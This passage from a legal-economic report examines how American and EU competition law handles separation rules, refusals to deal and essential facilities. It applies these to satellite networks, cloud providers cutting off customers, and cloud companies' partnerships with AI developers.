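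The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, twice rejected the FCC's reasoning. It found that the FCC had not explained why weaker access rules would prevent discrimination once the separation requirement was gone. Interim rules still let the companies offer some computing services without a separate subsidiary until the 1996 act changed the system.

Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, concludes that the inquiries contributed to the internet's success. Early online services could buy telephone lines without needing the approval of a carrier that might prefer to compete with them. The Free State Foundation (2009), a think tank that generally opposes such regulation, agreed that the rules had helped new online services while AT&T was dominant, but complained of long delays in changing them after they became outdated. Its agreement carries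 some weight because it is sceptical of such rules. But nobody can compare the result with an America that had no such rules, so the evidence is weaker than it is for the 1956 patents.

### Newspapers and broadcasters

The railroad and telephone rules mainly protected competition, but in 1975 the FCC adopted a rule to limit owners' influence over public opinion. It barred new combinations of a daily newspaper and a radio or television station in the same community. The FCC let most existing combinations continue because it feared that forced sales would disrupt good stations and reduce local ownership. It ordered owners to sell in only 16 cases, where one owner held the town's only daily paper and either its only broadcaster or its only television station.

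Newspaper owners objected that the FCC had not proved the ban would produce more varied views. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule anyway in *Federal Communications Commission v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978). It accepted that abuses by common owners were hard to document, and let the FCC rely on its judgement that it was "unrealistic to expect true diversity" from outlets with the same owner.

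The owners' free-speech argument failed because broadcast frequencies are scarce, and nobody has a right to a station in the way that everyone has a right to publish. The case is a limited precedent for social networks, which need no broadcast licence. A law that barred one company from owning both a social network and an AI developer would need a different defence.

The 1996 act required the FCC to review its ownership rules regularly and repeal those that no longer served the public interest. In 2017 the commission repealed the newspaper rule. An appeals court blocked the repeal over weak evidence about its effect on ownership by women and minorities, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). The News Media Alliance, a publishers' group, welcomed the ruling and argued that the ban had kept investment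 out of local news. The advocacy group Free Press replied that the Court had ruled only on procedure and deference to the agency. That is a fair reading, since the Court held only that the FCC had acted reasonably on sparse data. The Court had upheld the ban on a similar basis in 1978.

### Khan and the economists

Of the major separation rules in Khan's survey, only the one between banking and commerce was still in force by 2019. Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argued for applying separation to dominant digital platforms, to stop them from favouring their own products or copying those of businesses that rely on them.

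Khan objects to conduct rules mainly because companies still have a motive to break them, so an enforcer has to catch each breach. When Comcast, the largest American cable company, took over NBC Universal in 2011, the government imposed conditions to protect rivals, and Comcast broke some of them. Barriers to the flow of information within a company are even harder for outsiders to monitor. Khan would therefore bar a dominant platform from competing with businesses that need it to reach customers, and would review each ban every two or three years. The platform's owner could keep unrelated businesses.

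Separation can raise prices, as Khan acknowledges. Suppose an AI company sells a service over a network, neither has any running costs, and the number of customers is 100 minus the price in dollars. A single owner of both would earn the most, $2,500, by charging 50 customers $50 each. If the two are separate and set their own prices, the network earns the most by charging the AI company $50 per customer. The AI company then does best by charging $75, at which only 25 people buy, and the two companies together earn $1,875. Customers and owners are both worse off because each company adds its own markup. A fixed fee for access could avoid the problem, and so could real competition at either stage.

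Economists who model online marketplaces mostly doubt that a total ban on platforms selling alongside other sellers is the best remedy. Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022), in *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, found that a ban can hurt consumers even when the platform copies products and favours its own, and that rules against copying and favouritism worked better in the scenarios they considered most realistic. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that even a ban on favouritism can backfire, because the platform may raise its commissions and drive sellers away. Etro (2023) goes furthest, arguing in *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing* that theory rarely predicts harm. He disclosed in a related paper that he was consulting for Amazon. Other economists, including Bedre-Defolie and Anderson in *Online trade platforms*, describe conditions in which a platform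 that also sells may harm both consumers and sellers.

These models weaken the case for a blanket ban, but they do not fully refute Khan's argument. They describe marketplaces that earn commissions from sellers, but a satellite or telephone network may earn nothing extra when a rival's service does well on it. They also leave out some of Khan's reasons for separation, such as concern about concentrated political power. The narrower rules that Hagiu and colleagues prefer work only if someone can detect copying and favouritism, and in 1971 the FCC doubted that it could.

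### The Time Warner case

Without a separation rule, the government can keep a network and a dependent business apart mainly by challenging their merger. In 2016 AT&T, which already owned the satellite broadcaster DirecTV, agreed to buy Time Warner, the owner of CNN, HBO and other channels. The Justice Department sued in November 2017. It was the department's first court challenge to a purely vertical merger since the 1970s, according to Bracewell's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Vertical Merger of AT&T and Time Warner*.

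The government argued that the merger would give Time Warner's Turner division more bargaining power over cable companies that competed with AT&T's DirecTV. Turner sold channels to those companies and could withdraw them if talks over fees broke down, but it would lose fees and advertising revenue. After the merger, AT&T's profits from customers who switched to DirecTV during a blackout would offset some of that loss, so Turner could demand higher fees. The government's economist, Carl Shapiro, estimated that rivals would pay $587 million more a year and AT&T would save $352 million a year. He put the net cost to consumers at $286 million a year.

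A week after the suit was filed, Turner irrevocably offered about 1,000 distributors the right, for seven years, to take fee disputes to an arbitrator and keep the channels in the meantime. Shapiro's model did not account for that offer. AT&T's economist, Dennis Carlton, studied earlier mergers in the industry and found no statistically significant effect on prices, and the government had no comparable study.

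The trial judge ruled for AT&T in June 2018, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the ruling in *United States of America v. AT&T, Inc., et al* (2019). When two direct competitors merge, the government can use their combined market share to create a presumption of harm. A vertical merger does not immediately change anyone's share, so the government has to prove likely harm from the facts of the case. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the trial judge's decision for clear error and found none, but it did not find that vertical mergers are generally harmless. In 2022, AT&T spun off Time Warner's channels and studios into a merger with Discovery.

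The government would carry the same burden of proof if it challenged a merger between a network owner and an AI developer. Carlton could draw on several earlier television mergers, but networks and AI developers have merged so rarely that both sides would have to rely mostly on forecasts. A judge who found the two forecasts equally convincing would have to let the merger go ahead.

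## When antitrust law forces an owner to share

After a merger, a competitor that needs the merged company's network can still sue if the owner refuses access. In the United States, the competitor will probably lose. Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids a company to monopolise a market, but courts have long let even monopolists choose their customers. A firm's decision not to supply or connect with another firm, known as a refusal to deal, is illegal only in exceptional cases. Some of those cases involve an essential facility, an asset that rivals need to compete and cannot reasonably duplicate. The European Union is more willing to order access, and in 2025 its highest court made some of those orders easier to obtain.

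### Bridges, news and electricity

In the early 1900s, a railroad that wanted to cross the Mississippi at St Louis had to deal with the Terminal Railroad Association, which had bought the city's two railway bridges and its main ferry company. Fourteen railroads owned the association, and the government asked the courts to break it up. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Supreme Court left the association intact because a single shared terminal had advantages, but ordered its owners to admit other railroads as joint owners on reasonable terms, and to serve those that did not join on terms as close to equal as possible.

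The Court reached a similar result for news in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers. Its bylaws barred members from selling news to outsiders and made it hard for a member's local competitor to join. The Court held that these restrictions were illegal even though a newspaper could survive on other agencies' reports. It also rejected a free-speech defence, because the First Amendment does not protect an agreement to keep others from publishing.

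In both cases competitors had agreed among themselves to keep others out, and courts are harsher on such agreements than on a company acting alone. *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) involved a single company. Otter Tail supplied electricity to households in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas, 91 per cent of the towns in its area. When its franchises expired, a few towns voted to run their own local systems and needed to buy power in bulk. Otter Tail refused to sell it to two of them, Elbow Lake and Hankinson, or to carry power from other suppliers over its lines, the only ones available. Elbow Lake built its own generating plant, and Hankinson gave up and renewed Otter Tail's franchise.

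Justice William Douglas, writing for a four-to-three majority, held that Otter Tail had used its monopoly power to shut out competition. The company had objected that a federal regulator could already order it to connect to other systems. Douglas replied that the regulator's power was limited and that Congress had mostly relied on voluntary deals, which left room for antitrust law. The dissenters pointed out that Congress had considered making power companies common carriers and had declined, so they thought judges should not impose that duty. SpaceX could make the same argument about satellite broadband.

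The D.C. Circuit first used the name "essential facilities" in 1977, according to Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds*, and six years later the Seventh Circuit turned the idea into a test. MCI, a long-distance telephone company, needed AT&T's local networks to reach its own customers, and AT&T had refused it some connections. A jury verdict produced a judgment of $1.8 billion after the automatic tripling of damages. Judge Richard Cudahy (1983), in *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co*, upheld the finding that AT&T had illegally denied MCI access. The court ordered a new trial on damages, though, and a second jury's award came to about $113 million after tripling. Under the court's test, a plaintiff has to prove four things:

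1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide access.

### From Aspen to Trinko

*Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985) gave plaintiffs a different argument. One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It demanded a larger share of the proceeds and ended the arrangement when the smaller company refused. The smaller company then tried to assemble its own four-mountain ticket, but the larger one would not sell it lift tickets even at full retail price. The smaller company's share of skiing in Aspen fell from about 20 per cent to 11 per cent in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the smaller company. The larger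 company had ended a presumably profitable deal and then turned away a customer willing to pay full price, which suggested that it was giving up money to weaken a competitor.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) left little room for liability beyond those facts. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors. Curtis Trinko's law firm, a customer of AT&T, alleged that Verizon gave those competitors inferior access to discourage people from switching to them. The Court placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and held that it did not help Trinko, who had not alleged that Verizon had ever dealt with its rivals voluntarily. The Court neither accepted nor rejected the essential facilities doctrine, but said that it serves no purpose where a regulator can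 already compel access, a position that is hard to reconcile with *Otter Tail*.

Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion gave three reasons for leaving monopolists free to refuse to share. The first was that forced sharing can discourage investment. SpaceX, for example, launched thousands of satellites before it knew whether enough people would subscribe. If competitors could demand capacity afterwards at a price set by a judge, SpaceX would have had less reason to build its network, and the competitors would have less reason to build their own.

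The second was that judges are bad at setting prices and other terms. Suppose a network costs $1 billion a year to run however much traffic it carries, and a rival AI developer wants 2 per cent of its capacity. Carrying the rival's traffic would add almost nothing to that cost, but a proportionate share of it would be $20 million. If the rival would take $50 million in profit from the owner's AI business, the owner could argue that a fair price must also cover that loss. Each side could find an economist to defend its figure, and the judge would then have to supervise delivery times, repairs and price changes for years.

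Scalia's third reason was that competitors who have to negotiate with each other may start to collude. This seems the weakest of the three for communications networks, whose owners routinely buy from and sell to one another.

The pricing problem is also easier when the owner already sells the same thing to others. In *Aspen*, a court could look up the price of a lift ticket. The legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp also criticizes Scalia's use of precedent in *The Antitrust Law of Refusal to Deal* (2026), on his blog The Monopoly Problem. Scalia quoted a 1919 decision on a trader's right to choose its customers, but left out the opening phrase, which limited the right to companies with no "purpose to create or maintain a monopoly".

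An owner may not need to refuse a rival access if it can charge the rival a high wholesale price and its own customers a low retail price. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this price squeeze is legal if the owner has no antitrust duty to supply the rival and its retail price is not predatory. The justices would not combine two failed claims and "alchemize them into a new form of antitrust liability", as Law360's *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions* (2026) recounts. In 2024, however, the Fourth Circuit let a power producer rely on several of Duke Energy's actions taken together. Duke later settled the case.

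### American rulings in 2025 and 2026

AliveCor, a medical technology company, made software that used heart-rate readings from the Apple Watch to detect an irregular heartbeat. In 2018 Apple changed how the watch calculated those readings, stopped sharing the old kind, and released its own detection feature. AliveCor's software no longer worked reliably. The company sued, citing internal Apple discussions of how changes could harm competitors' features. In January 2026 a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Apple in *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (Friedland, 2026). Judge Michelle Friedland reasoned that the old readings could not be essential for competing with Apple's feature, because that feature did not use them. Apple also gave outside developers the data its own feature used. AliveCor replied that this data supported only a worse product, but Friedland held that the doctrine does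 not entitle a competitor to whatever would let it compete most effectively.

AliveCor had not argued that *Aspen* applied. The Network Law Review notes that the Ninth Circuit seemed to treat essential facilities as an exception separate from *Aspen*, while other courts have recognised only *Aspen*. A plaintiff's chances therefore depend partly on where it sues.

Plaintiffs have done better when they could show more than a refusal to deal. Jonathan Kanter (2026), who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden and favoured stronger enforcement, highlights a Seventh Circuit case in *Antitrust for the AI Era*. Comcast controlled the exchanges through which cable companies sold local advertising, and allegedly shut out smaller cable companies unless they hired it as their sales agent. In 2020 the court rejected Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had ended duty-to-deal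 claims. CoStar (2026), a property-data company, told the Supreme Court that the Ninth Circuit now lets plaintiffs avoid *Trinko* by "calling a refusal-to-deal claim something else". Its opponent denied this, and the justices declined to hear the case in March.

In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit also revived two lawsuits against Align, which makes Invisalign tooth aligners and the scanners dentists use to measure patients for them. According to Hovenkamp, Align wanted 3Shape, a Danish company that makes a competing scanner, to limit that scanner to Align's aligners. 3Shape refused, and Align later ended the arrangement that let 3Shape's scanners work with Invisalign. The court ruled that a jury should decide whether Align's stated reason for ending it was a pretext.

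The parties and their supporters disagreed about how good a reason for refusing to share has to be. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2024) that the reason must be sufficient as well as valid. Gregory Werden (2024), in *Clarifying Antitrust Law by Straightening Teeth*, prefers a rule that makes a refusal illegal only if it would make no economic sense apart from its harm to competition. The Ninth Circuit declined to balance a genuine reason against the harm in ordinary cases, so a company with a real but modest reason should usually win.

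The judges also distinguished a competitor that wants to copy the owner's main technology from one that only wants its own product to connect. 3Shape did not want to make Invisalign aligners. Hovenkamp considers this distinction extremely important because connecting a product raises fewer worries about free-riding. The distinction would help a rival AI developer that wanted to use a satellite network without entering the satellite business.

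### Access under European law

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant company from abusing its position. In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters in Ireland and Britain each published a weekly guide to their own programmes and refused to license their listings to Magill, an Irish publisher that wanted to produce one guide to all the channels. The EU's Court of Justice upheld an order to license them. Magill could not make the guide without the listings, and viewers wanted a combined guide, which nobody offered. The broadcasters had no good reason to refuse and were keeping the market for guides to themselves.

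Three years later, in *Bronner*, the Court set strict conditions. Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted a much larger publisher to carry it on its nationwide home-delivery service. The Court held that a refusal is an abuse only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable. The delivery service was not indispensable, because Bronner could still sell papers by post and in shops. He would also have had to show that a second service would be uneconomic even for a newspaper as large as the owner's, not just that his own paper was too small to pay for one.

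Microsoft lost a case under a somewhat looser test in 2007. Windows ran on more than 90 per cent of personal computers, and Microsoft had withheld technical information that competitors' servers needed to work smoothly with it. A lower EU court upheld an order to disclose the information because the refusal endangered effective competition, even though some competitors had survived. The later dispute over price supports Scalia's worry about terms. In 2008, four years after the original order, the European Commission fined Microsoft €899 million for charging too much for the information, and a court later reduced the fine to €860 million.

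The biggest recent change came from a dispute over an app for electric cars. In 2018 Enel X Italia launched JuicePass, which helps drivers find and reserve charging points, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto, the system that shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking's refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025).

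Google argued that JuicePass did not need Android Auto, since drivers could use the app on their phones. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the judges held that such a refusal can be an abuse even if access would only make the app more attractive. *Bronner*'s requirement of indispensability does not apply when a dominant company has developed its platform for others to use as well. Google could still refuse if compatibility would endanger the platform's security or was technically impossible. Otherwise it might have to develop the missing software, in return for appropriate payment, as Clifford Chance's *EU Court Rules* (2025) explains. Competition authorities also still have to show that the refusal is capable of harming competition, according to Ashurst's *Does the Essential Facilities Doctrine stand after the Android Auto ruling?*

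The distinction is sensible because an owner that invites outsiders onto its platform has already decided that sharing is worth the investment. But it could discourage owners from opening their platforms, since those that stay closed keep the protection of *Bronner*. *Aspen* creates a similar incentive in the United States, where a company that has never dealt with a rival is safer than one that stops dealing with it. WhatsApp looks more like Android Auto than like Bronner's delivery service, because its owner had let outside businesses in before it restricted rival chatbots.

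### Duties set in advance

These cases have taken years, while an AI model can become outdated in a few months. Enel asked for access in 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2025. The lawsuits against Align date from 2020 and 2021 and have not yet reached a jury. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 avoids part of the delay by imposing duties on certain companies before anyone proves an abuse.

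The act applies to large platform companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it runs a platform with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 annual business users in the EU, and has either a market value of at least €75 billion or annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion. A company can try to rebut the presumption. Once designated, it has six months to comply, and the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue if it doesn't.

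A gatekeeper that owns a phone operating system has to give competitors free access to the same features that its own devices and services use. It may not rank its own products above others' in search results, or use business customers' private data to compete with them. A large messaging app has to let smaller ones connect to it on request. The Commission can act faster because it does not have to define a market or prove harm in each case. However, the rules may prohibit conduct that does no harm. Apple delayed several features in the EU in 2024, arguing that the duty to open them to competitors could weaken security.

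The act covers only the kinds of service it lists, including operating systems, social networks, messaging apps, virtual assistants and cloud computing. Internet access is not listed, so Starlink falls outside the act however large it becomes. Social networks are listed, but in October 2024 the Commission decided not to designate X. By the end of 2025, it had only begun investigating whether to designate two cloud services.

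### A rival that needs satellite capacity

Suppose a small developer sells an AI assistant that helps ships' crews repair their engines. It asks a satellite operator for bulk capacity so it can sell the assistant and an internet connection as one package. The operator, which sells its own AI assistant to shipping companies, refuses.

In an American court, the developer would first have to define a market and show that the operator has monopoly power in it, and many claims fail at this step. In January 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers SpaceX's home state of Texas, rejected refusal-to-deal and essential facilities claims against Vizient, a purchasing company. The plaintiff's proposed market left out other sales channels that buyers could reasonably use, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2026 First Quarter Update* (2026). The developer would have the same problem if its proposed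 market included only one operator's satellites.

Whether the market includes older satellites in high orbit would depend on how crews use the assistant. Those satellites are about 36,000 kilometres up, which adds a delay of roughly half a second between a question and its answer. The delay hardly matters for a typed question about a fuel pump, but it would spoil a spoken conversation during a repair. Evidence that ships had switched between the two kinds of service would probably count for more than either side's engineering arguments.

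The first part of the *MCI* test would depend on the operator's market share and on whether it could raise prices without losing customers. For the second part, the developer would have to show that it cannot launch its own satellite network, which is clearly true, and that it could not buy capacity elsewhere. The court would therefore want coverage maps and price quotes from other operators, such as Amazon and Eutelsat.

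The third part, denial of access, could be the hardest. If a ship already has a satellite dish, its crew can use the developer's assistant over the ordinary internet connection. The operator has refused the developer only a more profitable way to sell, which the Ninth Circuit does not count as denial. The developer would have a much stronger case if the operator blocked or slowed the assistant's traffic. The best evidence for the fourth part, feasibility, would be the operator's records of spare capacity on shipping routes and any bulk contracts it had signed with other resellers. *Trinko*'s point about regulators would help the operator less than it helped Verizon, because no American regulator currently requires the operator to share its satellites.

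Under *Aspen*, the history between the two companies matters most. If the operator had never supplied the developer, the claim would almost certainly fail. But if it had sold the developer capacity for two years, cancelled the contract a month after launching its own assistant, and then turned down an offer to pay the full list price, it would appear to be sacrificing profit to weaken a competitor. The operator could answer that its network was congested, and internal emails and traffic records might show whether it believed this at the time.

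The developer would also have a better case if the operator had offered capacity only if the developer stopped using other satellite networks. Courts can treat such a condition as exclusive dealing, and *Trinko* is less of an obstacle to exclusive-dealing claims. The U.S. Department of Justice also distinguished conditional from unconditional refusals in a 2008 report that it later withdrew, though it was otherwise sceptical of forced sharing in that report.

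In the EU, the developer would have to show that the operator is dominant, and then the parties would argue over which test applies. The developer would say that the operator built its network to carry other companies' traffic, as Google built Android Auto to run other companies' apps. The operator would reply that *Android Auto* concerned software, whereas each new user of a satellite takes up capacity others could have used. EU courts have not settled the point. If the operator already sold bulk capacity to resellers, the developer would have the better argument.

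If *Bronner* applied, the developer would probably lose. It would have to prove that no other network could replace the operator's, that building a second one would be uneconomic even at the operator's scale, and that the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the developer. Several satellite networks exist, which would weaken its case on the first two points, and sales to ships through ordinary connections would weaken it on the third. The operator could also try to justify its refusal with evidence of congestion.

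Under *Android Auto*, it could be enough that the package made the assistant more attractive and that the refusal was capable of harming competition. Lost orders from shipping companies would be useful evidence of harm. The operator would then need a real technical or security reason for refusing. A shortage of capacity might qualify if the operator had also limited sales to customers of its own assistant. If the operator blocked the assistant's traffic instead, the developer might not need competition law, because the EU has had net neutrality rules since 2015.

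### Customers who are not competitors

Unlike the developer in this example, an army, a hospital or a court that loses its connection usually doesn't compete with the operator. Antitrust law protects competition rather than continuity of service, so it offers these customers little unless the cut-off also weakens a competitor.

Even a customer harmed by the exclusion of a competitor may not be able to sue. In *Trinko*, Justice John Paul Stevens would have dismissed the case because the law firm's injury derived from AT&T's, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decides Major Monopolization Case*. Only two other justices joined him, and customers can sometimes bring such claims. Dental practices and individual consumers sued Align, according to A&O Shearman (2026), and no scanner maker was among the plaintiffs in those cases. But the plaintiffs alleged that Align was monopolising markets in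 which they were buyers. The towns in *Otter Tail* were also customers, but they wanted to replace the company as the local supplier, and the federal government brought the case.

The Supreme Court held in 1978 that foreign governments can sue under American antitrust law. But a 1982 statute excludes most harm abroad unless the conduct also directly affects American commerce. A ministry whose troops lost service outside the United States would struggle to meet that condition.

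European law gives customers somewhat more protection. Article 102 also forbids dominant companies from imposing unfair trading conditions, and in *United Brands* (1978) the Court of Justice held that a dominant company cannot simply stop supplying a long-standing customer whose orders are normal. But that customer was a banana distributor, and the Court was concerned about the effect on independent traders. An army would have to persuade judges to extend the rule to a buyer that does not resell what it buys. If a government had ordered the operator to cut the service, the operator could also argue that the decision was not its own.

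## Cloud providers that cut off customers and rent computing to rival AI developers

A business can lose its website, email and files within minutes if its cloud company disables its account. Amazon and Microsoft have fully or partly cut off customers in five well-known cases since 2010. The companies made three of the decisions themselves, although a senator's staff had asked about one beforehand. In the other two, Microsoft was responding to sanctions. American law probably left it little choice in one case, but it may have gone further than European law required in the other.

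### Three decisions by the companies

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. Attackers were flooding its website with traffic, so WikiLeaks moved the site to servers rented from Amazon. On 30 November, staff working for Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked Amazon about WikiLeaks. Amazon removed the site the next day, and WikiLeaks seems to have had a day's warning at most.

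Lieberman had no power to order the removal, and Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted it. It said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service, which required customers to control the rights to their content and not to injure anyone with it. The rights claim is odd, because American copyright law does not protect documents written by federal officials. The risk of injury is a better reason, because some cables named people who had spoken to diplomats confidentially. Amazon may have believed both reasons and still acted when it did because of the inquiry from Lieberman's staff.

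WikiLeaks moved to European hosts and did not sue Amazon. The First Amendment would not have helped it much, because it restrains the government rather than private companies. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce a company into punishing someone's speech, but WikiLeaks would have had to prove a threat, and a phone call alone would not have been enough. Contract law can offer more help, as it did in 2013, when Iceland's Supreme Court ordered a payment company to reopen an account used to collect donations for WikiLeaks.

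Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, got slightly more warning. Amazon had been sending it examples of violent posts since November 2020. After a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Google and Apple removed Parler from their app stores. On the evening of Saturday 9 January, Amazon told Parler it would suspend its account at the end of Sunday. Amazon cited 98 posts that encouraged violence and said Parler had no effective way to remove such material.

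Parler sued on the Monday and asked for an injunction to restore its service while the case continued. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January. Parler argued that Amazon had ignored a clause giving Parler 30 days to fix a breach before Amazon could terminate the contract. But another clause let Amazon suspend an account at once if its content broke the rules, and Parler did not deny that some of its content had. Parler also alleged that Amazon had conspired with Twitter, a larger rival, to remove a competitor. Rothstein called the evidence for this "dwindlingly slight". Amazon was not yet hosting Twitter's main feed, so Parler could not show that Amazon had tolerated the same kind of posts from a favoured customer.

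Rothstein also weighed the harm on each side. Parler had conceded that money could make up for much of its loss, while an injunction would have forced Amazon to host posts that urged violence. Parler stayed mostly offline until mid-February, when a smaller company agreed to host it. In March, Parler dropped the federal case and filed another in state court.

The third case involved a much more powerful customer, Israel's defence ministry. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, hired an outside law firm to investigate. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. It discussed the decision with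 the ministry first but did not publish how much notice it gave. It continued other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

Microsoft relied on its own business records and said it had not looked at the unit's files. The records showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and which AI services it had bought, and they supported parts of the press reports. The unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere by then, so the decision probably did it little harm. Microsoft employees and outside campaigners had pressed for a cut-off for months, but no government is known to have ordered one.

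### Two decisions under sanctions

On 6 February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor, was the first person sanctioned. The order forbids Americans and American companies to provide services to anyone sanctioned under it, and a deliberate breach can be a crime. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and switched to a Swiss provider.

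Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. Both accounts can be true, because the court could keep its service while one official lost his. Microsoft declined to explain exactly how the disconnection happened, so it is unclear whether its engineers or the court's staff disabled the account.

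This is a case of state compulsion, though there is some doubt about how far the order reached. Microsoft's customer was the court, which was not on the sanctions list, but Khan, who was, used the services the court bought. Microsoft could have asked the US Treasury for a licence to keep serving him, or challenged the order. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine blocked enforcement of the order against two American human rights advocates who worked with the prosecutor's office, because it restricted their speech. That ruling did not cover email providers. The court reduced its dependence on Microsoft, and in October 2025 it confirmed plans to replace the company's office software with a German open-source package.

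The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company 49 per cent owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Because of the sanctions, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services four days later. Nayara said it had no warning and could not reach its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full.

Nayara argued that EU sanctions did not bind an American company serving an Indian one. The sanctions do bind companies based in the EU and business done there, and Microsoft has large subsidiaries and data centres in Europe, so its lawyers may have worried that part of the service ran through them. Nobody has produced an order telling Microsoft to suspend the service, so the suspension is best described as anticipation of sanctions. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July. Microsoft restored the service within about two days and said it was discussing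 the matter with the EU. The lawsuit then ended without a ruling on what European law required.

Nayara is the only one of the five customers known to have regained service from the same provider. Unlike the others, it could turn to a court in its own country that had authority over Microsoft's local business and no reason to defer to the EU.

A cloud company that keeps serving a customer on a sanctions list risks prosecution, while one that wrongly disconnects a customer usually risks a contract claim. Standard cloud contracts cap damages for such claims, often at about a year's fees, so lawyers will usually advise disconnection even when the sanctions probably do not apply.

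### Investors that are also suppliers

Unlike these customers, some of Amazon's and Microsoft's largest cloud customers compete with them in AI. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then chaired by Lina Khan, ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of how these partnerships worked.

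Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Much of this money came back as cloud revenue, which the staff called circular spending. OpenAI had promised to spend billions with Microsoft, and Anthropic had promised at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. The $3 billion was more than Google had invested. One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but internal documents from more than one company linked the two. One company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

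The partnerships also gave the cloud companies some influence over what their partners sold. At least one AI developer had to keep the models on its investor's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it could not release a better model to its own customers first. Such a term protects cloud customers from getting an inferior product, but it also removes one way the developer could win those customers for itself.

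The staff worried that when chips were scarce, a cloud company might favour the AI developer it had invested in over developers outside the partnerships. In 2023 one of the companies wrote in an internal document that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing. The document shows a shortage, but not an attempt to hold back competitors. A cloud company with no AI investments would also favour customers who signed long contracts.

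A partner could also find it hard to leave. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google design AI chips that customers can only rent, so a developer that builds its software around one of those chips may have to rewrite some of that software when it changes supplier.

The staff's evidence is probably strongest on the information that cloud companies gained through their partnerships. All three companies could see how much computing their partners used and which models customers preferred. At least one compared the use of its own models with the use of others on its platform and based business decisions on the results. Another described the information from its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for AI infrastructure, according to the FTC. These documents show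 that the companies found the information useful, but not that anyone used a partner's secrets to build a competing model. The staff also left open how the companies shared information between their cloud, investment and AI teams.

The study was limited. It drew on documents from five companies up to September 2024, the FTC blacked out many passages to protect trade secrets, and the staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), a Republican commissioner who became the agency's chairman a few days later, cautioned that the work had been quick and narrow. Britain's competition authority also looked into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and closed both inquiries.

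The partnerships have since become less exclusive and much larger. Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025 but kept the right to match other offers for new capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a more conventional company. After the reorganisation, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Within days OpenAI also signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

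Anthropic also spread its purchases more widely. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips, and a month later it added Microsoft as a supplier. It can now move some work between Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, which makes it harder for any one supplier to shut it down. But it has also committed to spend far more, and a long spending commitment can keep a customer with a supplier even after the technical obstacles to leaving are gone.

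### SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google

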